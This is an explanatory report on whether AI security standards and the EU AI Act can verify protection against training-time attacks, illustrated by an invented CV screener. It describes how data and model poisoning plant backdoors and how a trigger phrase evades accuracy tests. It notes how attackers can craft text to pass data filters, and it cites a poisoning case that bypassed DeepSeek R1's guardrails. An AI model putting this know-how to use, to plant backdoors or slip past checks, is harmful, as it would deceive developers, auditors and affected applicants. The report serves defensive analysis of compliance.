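# Verifying what AI security standards require against data poisoning and other training-time attacks

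## Training-time attacks and what it means to verify a requirement

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour. A training-time attack alters a model by tampering with its training data, its training process or the ready-made parts that go into it. Researchers built the first known one in 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces how such attacks spread from there to spam filters, malware detectors, image recognition and language models. Laws and technical standards now require developers to protect their systems against these attacks, some in precise terms but many in loose ones. It can be hard to judge whether a developer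 has complied, because a model can still pass all its ordinary tests after a successful attack.

Most of the difficulties show up in a small invented case. An employer gets more applications than its staff can read, so it uses a CV screener, a classifier that marks each CV "shortlist" or "reject". The screener's developer downloaded a free language model and trained it further on 1,000,000 documents, mainly CVs and professional profiles, most of them scraped from the web. Contract workers labelled each document as worth shortlisting or not. All figures given for the screener are invented too, but developers commonly build on downloaded models and scraped text.

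### How a model is trained, and where an attacker can get in

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each training example, a program compares the model's answer with the label (the answer that a person or another program has attached to the example) and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules the model follows, such as what makes a good accountant. The parameters come to encode whatever patterns in the data reduce the error, whether those patterns are real or planted by an attacker.

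Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training on huge amounts of web text teaches the model to predict the next word. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples then shapes how it responds, and developers often add a round in which people rate its answers. The screener's developer added one more round of fine-tuning at the end.

Collected data is the easiest part to reach because an attacker needs no access to the developer. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Image and text collections often circulate as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents evidence that outsiders can get poison into web-scale training data at practical scale.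 Poisoning may be easier still in languages with less text online, where the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share. When developers publish their data sources and filtering tools, attackers can also test their poisoned data against them. In at least one real case, described by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text reached the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and gave users a way around its safety guardrails.

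Attackers can also corrupt the labels, for example by bribing a contract worker to mark weak CVs "shortlist". More often, the attacker supplies the examples but doesn't choose the labels, as when criminals submit files to a malware-sharing service and antivirus software labels them. Researchers call this "clean-label" poisoning.

User feedback matters wherever a system keeps learning after release. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), written for Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes regular fine-tuning on data from live operation in its general model of an AI system. The best-known poisoning incidents involved systems that learned from live data. Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than a day of conversation. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone submitted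 many near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal until classifiers misclassified that family. If the screener's developer feeds recruiters' "good match" clicks back into training, attackers could poison the screener the same way.

Developers commonly gather fine-tuning data from crowdworkers or open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the difficulty of vetting these contributions as the weak point. Attacking fine-tuning data usually takes more access than attacking pre-training data. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can reach pre-training by putting pages on the web, while reaching later stages requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline. The screener's fine-tuning data also comes from the web, however, so an outsider can reach it the same way.

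Model poisoning is tampering with a pre-trained model or component that someone else will use in training. An attacker can do this by publishing an altered model for others to download. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove the damage. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which hidden behaviour survived both a downstream user's fine-tuning and additional safety training, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that even tiny amounts of poison can carry over into later updates. The screener's developer could therefore check every one of its million documents and still inherit a fault from the model it started with.

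The last point of attack is the training code, including third-party libraries. One published attack lowers accuracy on chosen categories without changing the data, by manipulating only the random numbers that training uses.

Any claim of protection therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, how much of it they can change, and what they know. For the screener, the attacker might be an outsider who can place up to 500 documents among the scraped pages (0.05% of the total), cannot change the labels, and knows which language model the developer downloaded. Analysts often assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. This is rarely realistic, but a defence that holds against such an attacker does not depend on secrecy.

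### What the poison does

Some poisoning just makes the model worse. An early attack on spam filters used spam messages filled with words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate mail. The crudest method is to flip labels, but an attacker may have to flip a large percentage of the training set's labels to degrade the whole model.

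Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one input, or a handful, without affecting its general performance. An applicant could use it against a rival by planting profiles that closely resemble the rival's CV and getting them labelled "reject". The attack is harder without control of the labels. The attacker might, for instance, make small changes to an innocuous example so that the model's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. An intermediate form targets a whole subgroup, such as all graduates of one university, and needs more poisoned examples as the subgroup gets larger.

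A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) mentions a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a writing style.

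Suppose an attacker wants the screener to shortlist CVs that contain the phrase "certified in lattice bookkeeping". An attacker who controls the labels can insert weak CVs containing the phrase and mark them "shortlist". The model learns to rely on the phrase because nothing else in those CVs explains the label. An attacker who doesn't control the labels can publish strong CVs containing the phrase and let honest workers label them. Such clean-label backdoors typically need more examples, and one reason is that the CVs' real merits already explain most of the label. In both cases the attacker must reach the system twice, first to plant the association and later to present the trigger. The second step is easy with a CV screener because anyone can apply for a job.

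### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Developers usually test a classifier on examples that were not used in training and count how many it gets right. Say the developer holds back 10,000 ordinary CVs and the screener judges 90% of them correctly. The sampling error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. If poisoning had lowered accuracy to 80%, the drop would be more than thirty times the sampling error, and anyone who knew what an unpoisoned screener would have scored would notice it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore regard general degradation as usually detectable from standard performance measures, and Banerjee and Aarne reach the same view about sabotage of large models.

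A test set of 10,000 CVs is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. If the trigger phrase "certified in lattice bookkeeping" appears by chance in one CV in ten million, the expected number of test CVs that contain it is 10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.001. The trigger is therefore absent from 999 test sets out of a thousand, and on those the backdoored screener scores the same 90% as a clean one. A single CV containing the trigger would change the score by at most 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. A larger test set doesn't solve the problem, because a 95% chance of including the phrase even once would require about 30 million CVs. Guessing the trigger doesn't solve it either, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 1.6 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, and the trigger might not be a phrase at all.

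Measuring accuracy on ordinary CVs gives almost no information about behaviour on CVs with the trigger. Accuracy tests miss targeted poisoning for a similar reason, unless the test set happens to include the rival's CV. Subgroup poisoning is somewhat easier to detect, because a tester may see it if they think to break the results down by university.

### What verification means

Electropedia's *verification* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary adapted from the quality standard ISO 9000, defines the term as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Objective evidence can come from an inspection, a calculation or a review of documents. Everything then hangs on the word "specified". If the requirement is that a document exist, someone who has read the document has verified it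 completely, whatever the state of the model. (Mathematicians who work on neural networks often use the word more narrowly. For Sosnin and colleagues, verification means a method that declares a property true whenever it is true and never otherwise.)

Some requirements cannot be verified. Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, quotes an older software standard, IEEE 830, which defines a requirement as verifiable if "a cost-effective finite process exists" to show that the developer has implemented it. Poisoning requires a stricter definition. An accuracy test is finite and cost-effective, but it cannot verify that "the screener shall contain no backdoor" because it gives the same result whether or not the screener contains a backdoor. A verifiable requirement is therefore one with a feasible check whose result depends on whether the requirement is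 met.

Systems engineering guides list wording that makes requirements hard to verify. The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* covers whether compliance can be shown by test, demonstration, inspection or analysis, and flags "safe", "adequate", "appropriate" and "robust" as unverifiable. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE)'s *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) advises against escape clauses such as "as appropriate" and "where possible" and calls for measurable targets. In principle, AI standards face the same expectation. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the European standards that support the EU's AI Act must provide concrete, verifiable technical specifications. For robustness, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), this would require test suites, models of the possible faults, and documented, reproducible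 acceptance criteria, which are the stated measurements and thresholds that decide pass or fail.

A requirement's subject matters as much as the precision of its wording. The sentences below are invented for the screener. The "hash" in the first is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does.

| Kind | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record requirement | that a document, log, hash or signature exist | "The developer shall keep a signed list of all training files, with the source and hash of each." |
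| Process requirement | that the developer carry out an activity | "The developer shall scan the training data for poisoned documents before each training run." |
| Property requirement | that the system itself behave in a certain way | "An attacker who adds up to 500 documents to the training data shall not be able to change the decision on more than 1% of the test CVs, even by adding a phrase to them." |

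NASA makes a related distinction between requirements on people ("the responsible party shall perform…") and requirements on the product. Requirements for records and processes belong to the first group.

An auditor can verify the first sentence in an afternoon by recomputing some hashes. The second can also be checked, though it doesn't define what counts as a scan. The third is the only one about withstanding an attack, and it is the hardest to check despite its exact numbers. Verifying it as written takes a mathematical proof, because nobody can retrain the screener on every possible set of 500 documents, and testing a few dozen attacks could show only that those attacks fail.

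### Why a good record or a careful process does not give the property

Meeting the easy requirements does not imply meeting the hard one. A developer's list of files can be complete, and every hash can match, even though one of the files is a page the attacker wrote. Its hash is the correct hash of the poisoned page, and its listed source is the address where the attacker put it. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI workflows, acknowledges that the log shows what somebody recorded, and that whether the record matched reality is outside its scope.

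The car industry has far more experience with compliance records. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) collects thirteen documentation failures that became public between 2012 and 2024. The industry's own routine verification uncovered none of them. In the Volkswagen case, the cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted. The certification papers matched the test results, but neither matched the cars' emissions on the road. A backdoored model does the reverse, behaving well except when the trigger appears.

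The thirteen cases do not prove that routine checks are useless, because faults that such checks caught early would rarely have become scandals and entered the collection. Many of the firms had also falsified their evidence, whereas a developer with poisoned data may be entirely honest. That difference makes it harder to rely on records, because a developer's records can be truthful and complete even when the model is compromised.

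Even when a developer does the work a process requirement calls for, and does it well, poison can still get through. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a data filter catches 99.9% of planted documents, an attacker has to plant 250,000 to get 250 into the training set. That many would be conspicuous among the screener's million documents, but might not be in the web text behind the downloaded language model, which can run to billions of pages. The 99.9% also holds only for the kind of poison the developer tested the filter on. In the hypothetical attack that opens *AI Integrity*, the intruders first work out how the company's filter works and then write text that it will pass.

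Records do help after something has gone wrong. Once a recruiter notices absurd CVs on the shortlist, an investigator can try to trace the misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it, which Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics. This is possible only if the developer still knows which documents it used.

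## Which texts apply, and who checks compliance

The most important text for the developer of the CV screener is the EU's AI Act, which mentions data poisoning by name. Its requirement on poisoning does not apply until December 2027. The other main texts are standards and guidance, which developers follow by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, credit scoring or filtering job applications. The screener is therefore an Annex III system. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. The screener can't be exempt, because judging applicants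 by their CVs is profiling.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The screener's developer is its provider. The employer is a "deployer", with lighter duties, unless it puts its own brand on the screener or substantially modifies it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and other attacks.

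The law firm Lewis Silkin finds "some element of proportionality" in this wording. The Act does not specify what is appropriate, so the provider decides first, and an authority or a court may later disagree. A provider that trains a model only on readings from its own sensors could plausibly argue that it needs few defences against poisoning. The screener's developer would struggle to argue this, because it scrapes most of its data from the web and starts from a model someone else trained. It could still dispute how much it must do, since Article 15(5) sets no threshold. The qualifier also applies only to the list of measures, so a provider that reasonably leaves one out must still deliver a resilient system.

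*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these obligations in July 2026. Providers of Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 15. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

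If the developer sells its first copy of the screener before 2 December 2027, Article 15 will apply to that version, including copies sold later, only after a significant change in its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The regulation does not specify whether retraining on fresh data counts as a change in design. A developer could claim that retraining changes only the parameters, even though each retraining gives an attacker another chance to insert documents into the training data.

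### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Providers can choose how to show compliance, but a harmonised standard makes this easier. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the law presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the AI Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. This rule is in Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

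This could matter a great deal for poisoning. Suppose a standard specifies a way to scan training data and treats the scan as sufficient for resilience. Once the screener's developer runs the scan, the law presumes that the screener is resilient, without requiring proof that it is. An authority could challenge the presumption, but it would need evidence of a weakness, and a backdoor leaves little evidence until somebody uses the trigger.

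No such standard exists yet. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, to deliver standards for the Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. By October 2026 they had published only one, and it was not the one on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment on a text, from 15 May to 14 July 2026. The German standards body's catalogue (DIN, 2026) lists it as a draft and gives no result for the enquiry.

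The draft's scope repeats much of Article 15(5), including "where appropriate". According to DIN, the draft also contains "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. Article 15(5) has no such criteria, so how specific they are in the final text matters a great deal.

Reviewers may have had little chance to improve the criteria in prEN 18282. To make up for lost time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful enquiry, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. Comments made during the enquiry are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, an objection that some criterion cannot be tested would not change the first edition.

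Under the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards are late and no reference is likely to appear within a reasonable period. Following these specifications creates the same presumption. A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can also create a presumption, to the extent that the certificate covers Article 15.

The last route to compliance is the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. A high-risk AI system covered by the Act can count as compliant with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Act's essential requirements. According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, this applies only to what the provider's declaration of conformity under the Act covers. Anyone offered such a declaration as evidence about poisoning should therefore check whether it covers the training data and the downloaded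 model, or only ordinary software security.

### Standards and guidance without that legal effect

One finished European standard does cover AI security. ETSI, a third European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, in December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for the whole AI life cycle, and names data poisoning among the threats. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard, although it is a full European Standard and its number begins with "EN". The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to it. The screener's developer could therefore meet all its requirements and still get no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. In practice, the standard has force because customers write it into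 contracts.

ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems, on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to the abstract quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard "provides guidance" on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats such as data poisoning. Because guidance contains recommendations rather than requirements, a supplier's claim to be "27090 compliant" has no fixed meaning. An auditor would have to ask which recommendations the supplier adopted and how.

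In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting "control overlays" for AI in its IR 8605 series. An overlay adapts measures from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. The draft overlays are not binding. Federal agencies must use the catalogue itself, but private developers do so only by choice or under a contract.

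### What the supplier of the downloaded model owes

The screener's developer did not train its language model from scratch, so it depends on how careful the model's original developer was. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

The security duty is in Article 55, which covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not mention poisoning. A free model of the size a small company would fine-tune to sort CVs probably falls below the threshold,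 in which case its provider has no duties under Article 55.

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta, a large publisher of downloadable models, declined in 2025. The recitals of the 2026 regulation state that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The screener's developer can therefore learn from a provider's signature what the provider has undertaken to do, but not whether a particular model has been poisoned. The Act does not require an outside body to certify a general-purpose model before release.

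Providers of smaller models published under a free and open-source licence also do not have to supply the technical documentation that other general-purpose model providers owe to companies building on their models. However, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the system provider needs to comply. This rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

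Article 25(4), read literally, requires the screener's developer to have an agreement with the publisher of a model it simply downloaded. A standard licence on a download page hardly counts as such an agreement. The 2026 regulation also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. An auditor investigating model poisoning could reasonably start by asking for the agreement, because without one the developer may have no right to learn anything about how the model was trained.

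### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Who does the assessing depends on the kind of system.

| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as the CV screener | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
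| All other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Because the cybersecurity standard is missing, the provider of a face-recognition system cannot fully apply harmonised standards and has to go to a notified body. A manufacturer whose product law would allow self-assessment can use that option only if standards or common specifications cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The screener's developer, by contrast, assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. If none exists by December 2027, the developer will choose the criteria for resilience and decide whether it has met them.

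Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system satisfies the Act and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process matches the documentation. The annex prescribes no tests, for poisoning or anything else. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for it.

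The Commission can move Annex III systems such as the screener to outside assessment. In deciding, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What a notified body may see

Under Annex VII, a notified body starts by reviewing the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself.

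The notified body may access the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, makes a reasoned request, and has exhausted all other reasonable means without success. Leaving the model until last is sensible for most requirements, since it protects trade secrets and documents are often enough to assess conformity. It works poorly for poisoning, because some searches for backdoors need the parameters, and the body may run out of time or budget before it gets them. An assessor could argue that other means are quickly exhausted for poisoning, since accuracy tests reveal almost nothing about a backdoor, but the Act does not specify how much an assessor must try first.

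If the Commission did put the screener under Annex VII, the notified body could ask for all 1,000,000 training documents. At one minute each, reading them would take one person almost 16,700 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, so in practice the body would rely on samples and software. The data used to train the downloaded language model is a bigger problem, because the screener's developer never had it and cannot hand it over.

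The same access rules apply when a notified body assesses AI in a regulated product. In both cases, the body can visit the provider's premises, audit the provider periodically and run further tests. If the training data doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in regulated products.

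A system that keeps learning can change a lot in that time. A substantial modification normally triggers a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. If the screener's developer had documented weekly retraining on recruiters' "good match" clicks, the retraining would not trigger a new assessment. Someone who began planting false clicks a month after the first assessment would be attacking a model that no assessor had examined. Although the provider planned only the retraining, nobody could distinguish the attack's effects from the planned changes until the attack was discovered.

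### Access against independence

Self-assessment has a technical advantage. The screener's developer holds the data, code, parameters and training logs, and can retrain the model without some documents to see what changes, whereas a notified body may have to justify each further step. The developer also knows which batches of data arrived late or looked odd, details that may never be documented.

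A developer that assesses its own compliance has an incentive to pass, because it pays for every extra test and loses sales if one goes badly. The terms "where appropriate" and "resilient" have no agreed threshold, so the developer can settle every doubt in its own favour without lying. Self-assessment is weakest against an insider, since an employee who planted a backdoor might also help write the assessment.

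Outside assessment addresses only part of this. Notified bodies must be independent, although the provider chooses which one to use. Independence helps most when the developer knows about a problem and would rather not disclose it. After a successful poisoning attack, the developer may not know that the model is compromised, and an independent assessor who reads the same documents will be misled in the same way. The assessor's skill and access to the model then matter more than independence. The Act requires notified bodies to have staff with relevant technical knowledge, but the codes that define what each body may assess refer to product laws, biometric uses and technologies such as text or image processing. None of the codes refers to security, so a body authorised for text systems may never have looked for a backdoor.

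A developer who looked hard at the screener would probably find more than an outside assessor, but having an outside assessor would make it more likely that somebody looked at all. The Act has the developer assess the system and leaves outside checks to national market surveillance authorities, which can step in once the system is on sale. Under Article 74, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and training data their task requires. The authorities can also demand the source code, but only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient.

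An authority can use its right to see training data only if the data still exists. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity for ten years, but not the training data. Article 17 requires a procedure for retaining data but sets no retention period. The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, can order companies under its supervision to retain data. Its remit covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines, so the screener falls outside it. If its procedure allowed it, the developer could delete its million documents a year after training, and an authority investigating strange shortlists in the third year would find only a description of the documents.

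## Sorting the requirements by the evidence that could settle them

An assessor with full access to the screener still has to know what would count as a pass. The texts vary on this from one sentence to the next, so the only reliable approach is to ask what evidence would settle each provision. If two competent auditors working separately from the same evidence would probably reach different verdicts, the developer's result depends on which auditor it gets, because the wording doesn't decide the matter.

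Agreement between auditors proves little by itself. Two auditors will always agree on whether a hash matches, but that check doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

EN 304 223, the finished European standard on AI security, is the best text to start with because it is free to read and every provision is numbered.

### "Shall", "should" and the meaning of poisoning

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a developer can ignore every "should" in EN 304 223 and still conform to it. Most of the provisions that look useful against poisoning are recommendations.

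Five provisions in ETSI's text mention poisoning, three of them only in recommendations. Under these, developers should cover data poisoning in their threat modelling (5.1.3-1) and record the web address and collection time of public training data (5.2.4-2.1), and operators should analyse their logs for signs of poisoning (5.4.2-2). The other two mention it in binding requirements, but neither requires anyone to look for it. Provision 5.2.2-2 covers developers who offer outsiders an API to their model, and gives rapid poisoning as an example of what access limits can prevent. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document where public training data came from.

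Some provisions cover poisoning without naming it. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and the standard's definitions classify data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. Model poisoning is less clearly covered, because the standard doesn't define it and describes an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model through "specially crafted inputs". A tampered language model on a download site is hard to call an input. A strict reader could conclude that 5.1.2-2 protects the screener's million documents but leaves the downloaded model to the provisions on external components.

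Other texts define these attacks differently. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282 for the AI Act, adapts its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. The definition includes poisoning of data that a system uses or looks up while running, so a supplier could report a "data poisoning test" that did not cover the training data at all. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes model poisoning as direct manipulation of the model, usually during an update or in federated learning, where many devices train one model together. Its guide lists tampered components separately, as supply chain attacks, whereas the AI Act treats tampering with pre-trained components as model poisoning. Anyone comparing two suppliers' reports should first find out which attack each supplier means.

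### EN 304 223, provision by provision

Under the standard, the screener's developer is a "Developer" and the employer is a "System Operator". The table covers the provisions most directly relevant to training-time attacks.

| Provision | Force | Kind | Evidence that would settle it | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2: design and implement the system to withstand adversarial attacks | shall | Property | A proof, or measured results of attacks, for a stated attacker | No. The provision specifies neither an attacker nor a threshold |
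| 5.1.2-4: assess the risks of external components | shall | Process | The risk assessment of the downloaded model | On whether it exists, but not on whether it is thorough enough |
| 5.1.3-1: cover data poisoning in threat modelling | should | Process | The threat model | Yes |
| 5.2.1-4.1: apply checks and sanitisation to data | shall | Process | The scripts, their settings and a log of what they removed | Only on whether some check took place |
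| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on released models | shall | Process | The evaluation code and its results | On whether a run took place, but not on which evaluations it had to include |
| 5.2.4-1.2: release hashes of model components | shall | Record | The published hashes, recomputed from the files | Yes |
| 5.2.4-2: document the origin and use of public training data | shall | Record | The document | On whether it exists, but not on how detailed it must be |
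| 5.2.4-2.1: record the source and the date and time of collection | should | Record | The list, compared with a sample of the data | Yes |
| 5.2.5-1: test every released model as part of a security assessment | shall | Process | The test plan and report | On whether a test took place, but not on whether it had to cover poisoning |
| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | shall | Record | The logs | Mostly |
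| 5.4.2-2: analyse the logs for anomalies | should | Process | Alert settings and records of each review | Mostly |

Only 5.1.2-2 is a property requirement, and only on one reading. It requires developers to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand" attacks. An auditor who emphasizes "designed" can accept a threat model and a list of safeguards as evidence. Another auditor, emphasizing "ensure" and "implemented", can apply the requirement to the finished system and ask for the results of attacks on it. The second reading fits the wording better, but a developer could reasonably defend the first.

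The companion guide mostly supports the milder reading. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests meeting this provision through threat modelling, standard security controls, monitoring and recovery plans. It recommends test cases to verify that each control is effective, and lists poisoning among the attacks that a fraud-detection model's controls should address. But it contains no test case for poisoning and no figure for how much poisoning a system should withstand. If the screener's developer showed that 500 planted documents could change 3% of decisions, neither auditor could tell from the standard or the guide whether that result passes.

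#### Checks and sanitisation

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 looks like the standard's main defence against data poisoning. In one of the guide's scenarios, which is close to the screener, a mid-size company takes an open-access classification model and trains it further to detect fraud. The guide's only advice to this company on sanitisation is to remove incorrect or malicious entries that could skew the model's outputs, with no explanation of how to identify the malicious ones. For large text collections, the guide suggests scripts that look for bias, offensive language and duplicates, but a planted CV that reads like any other CV would pass all of these checks.

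The standard's definition of sanitisation is also a problem, because it describes cleaning that removes "malicious content". Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents among the screener's data and the developer's script removed 300 of them. An auditor who checks only that cleaning took place would pass the developer, but one who applies the definition literally would fail it because 200 planted documents remain. In a real audit nobody would know either number, so the second auditor could never establish the failure. In practice, then, the provision is a process requirement, despite its definition.

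It also limits the duty to what people can do "based on their access" to the data, and refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source. That clause covers access control, separate development environments, incident plans and similar matters. None of its provisions mentions open source, so it doesn't help the screener's developer, who started from a free model and scraped text.

One part of 5.2.1-4.1 is easy to verify. Developers must repeat the checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. If the screener retrains every week on recruiters' "good match" clicks, a year should produce 52 training runs and 52 logs of checks, and two auditors would count the same number of missing logs.

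Better measurements could narrow the disagreement about the rest. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI has published 18 metrics for data quality, and that tests on real datasets revealed privacy risks and gender bias. Auditors who compute the same metric on the same data should get the same number, whereas a requirement for "checks and sanitisation" doesn't give them that consistency. However, high-quality data can still be poisoned, since the strong, correctly labelled CVs in a clean-label attack are good data by most ordinary measures.

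#### Re-running evaluations

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires the screener's developer to re-run evaluations on the language model it downloaded, but doesn't specify which ones. The natural reading is that the developer repeats the publisher's tests. This would reveal scores the publisher had exaggerated or a file someone had damaged, but like any accuracy test, it would miss a well-made backdoor.

The guide loosens the provision further. It recommends a reusable set of tests for performance, accuracy, security and drift (gradual change in the data or the model's behaviour), but in its chatbot scenario the company can "consult external evaluations" of the language model instead of running its own. An auditor relying on the guide would therefore accept somebody else's results, while one relying on the standard would object that the company had not re-run any tests.

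#### Documenting public data

ETSI expects poisoned data to be discovered after training, "if at all". Provision 5.2.4-2 therefore requires developers to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it, so that investigators have the information they need later.

That document's usefulness depends on whether the screener's developer follows 5.2.4-2.1, under which the document should give at least the source, such as the address of the scraped page, and the date and time of collection. Because this is only a "should", the developer could meet the binding requirement with a paragraph explaining that it scraped public profile sites in spring 2026 and used the text for fine-tuning.

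The developer's records determine how many documents it must check after somebody reports an attack. For example, a profile site might announce that it hosted planted CVs from 1 to 10 March, when the developer had taken 3,000 documents from that site, 40 of them during those ten days. If the developer recorded addresses and times, a person can read the 40 suspect documents in 40 minutes. If it recorded only addresses, a person must read all 3,000, which takes 50 hours. If it has only the paragraph about profile sites, the suspect documents could be anywhere in the million.

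Even the recommended minimum doesn't include a copy or a hash of the page. Web pages change, so the address may lead to harmless text by the time anyone checks it. Hashes appear in 5.2.4-1.2, which applies only to model components that a developer makes available to others.

#### Security testing

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test what they release, "as part of a security assessment process", but it doesn't require the model to pass. A developer that tested the screener, found a weakness and released it anyway would conform to this provision, though it would have difficulty conforming to others.

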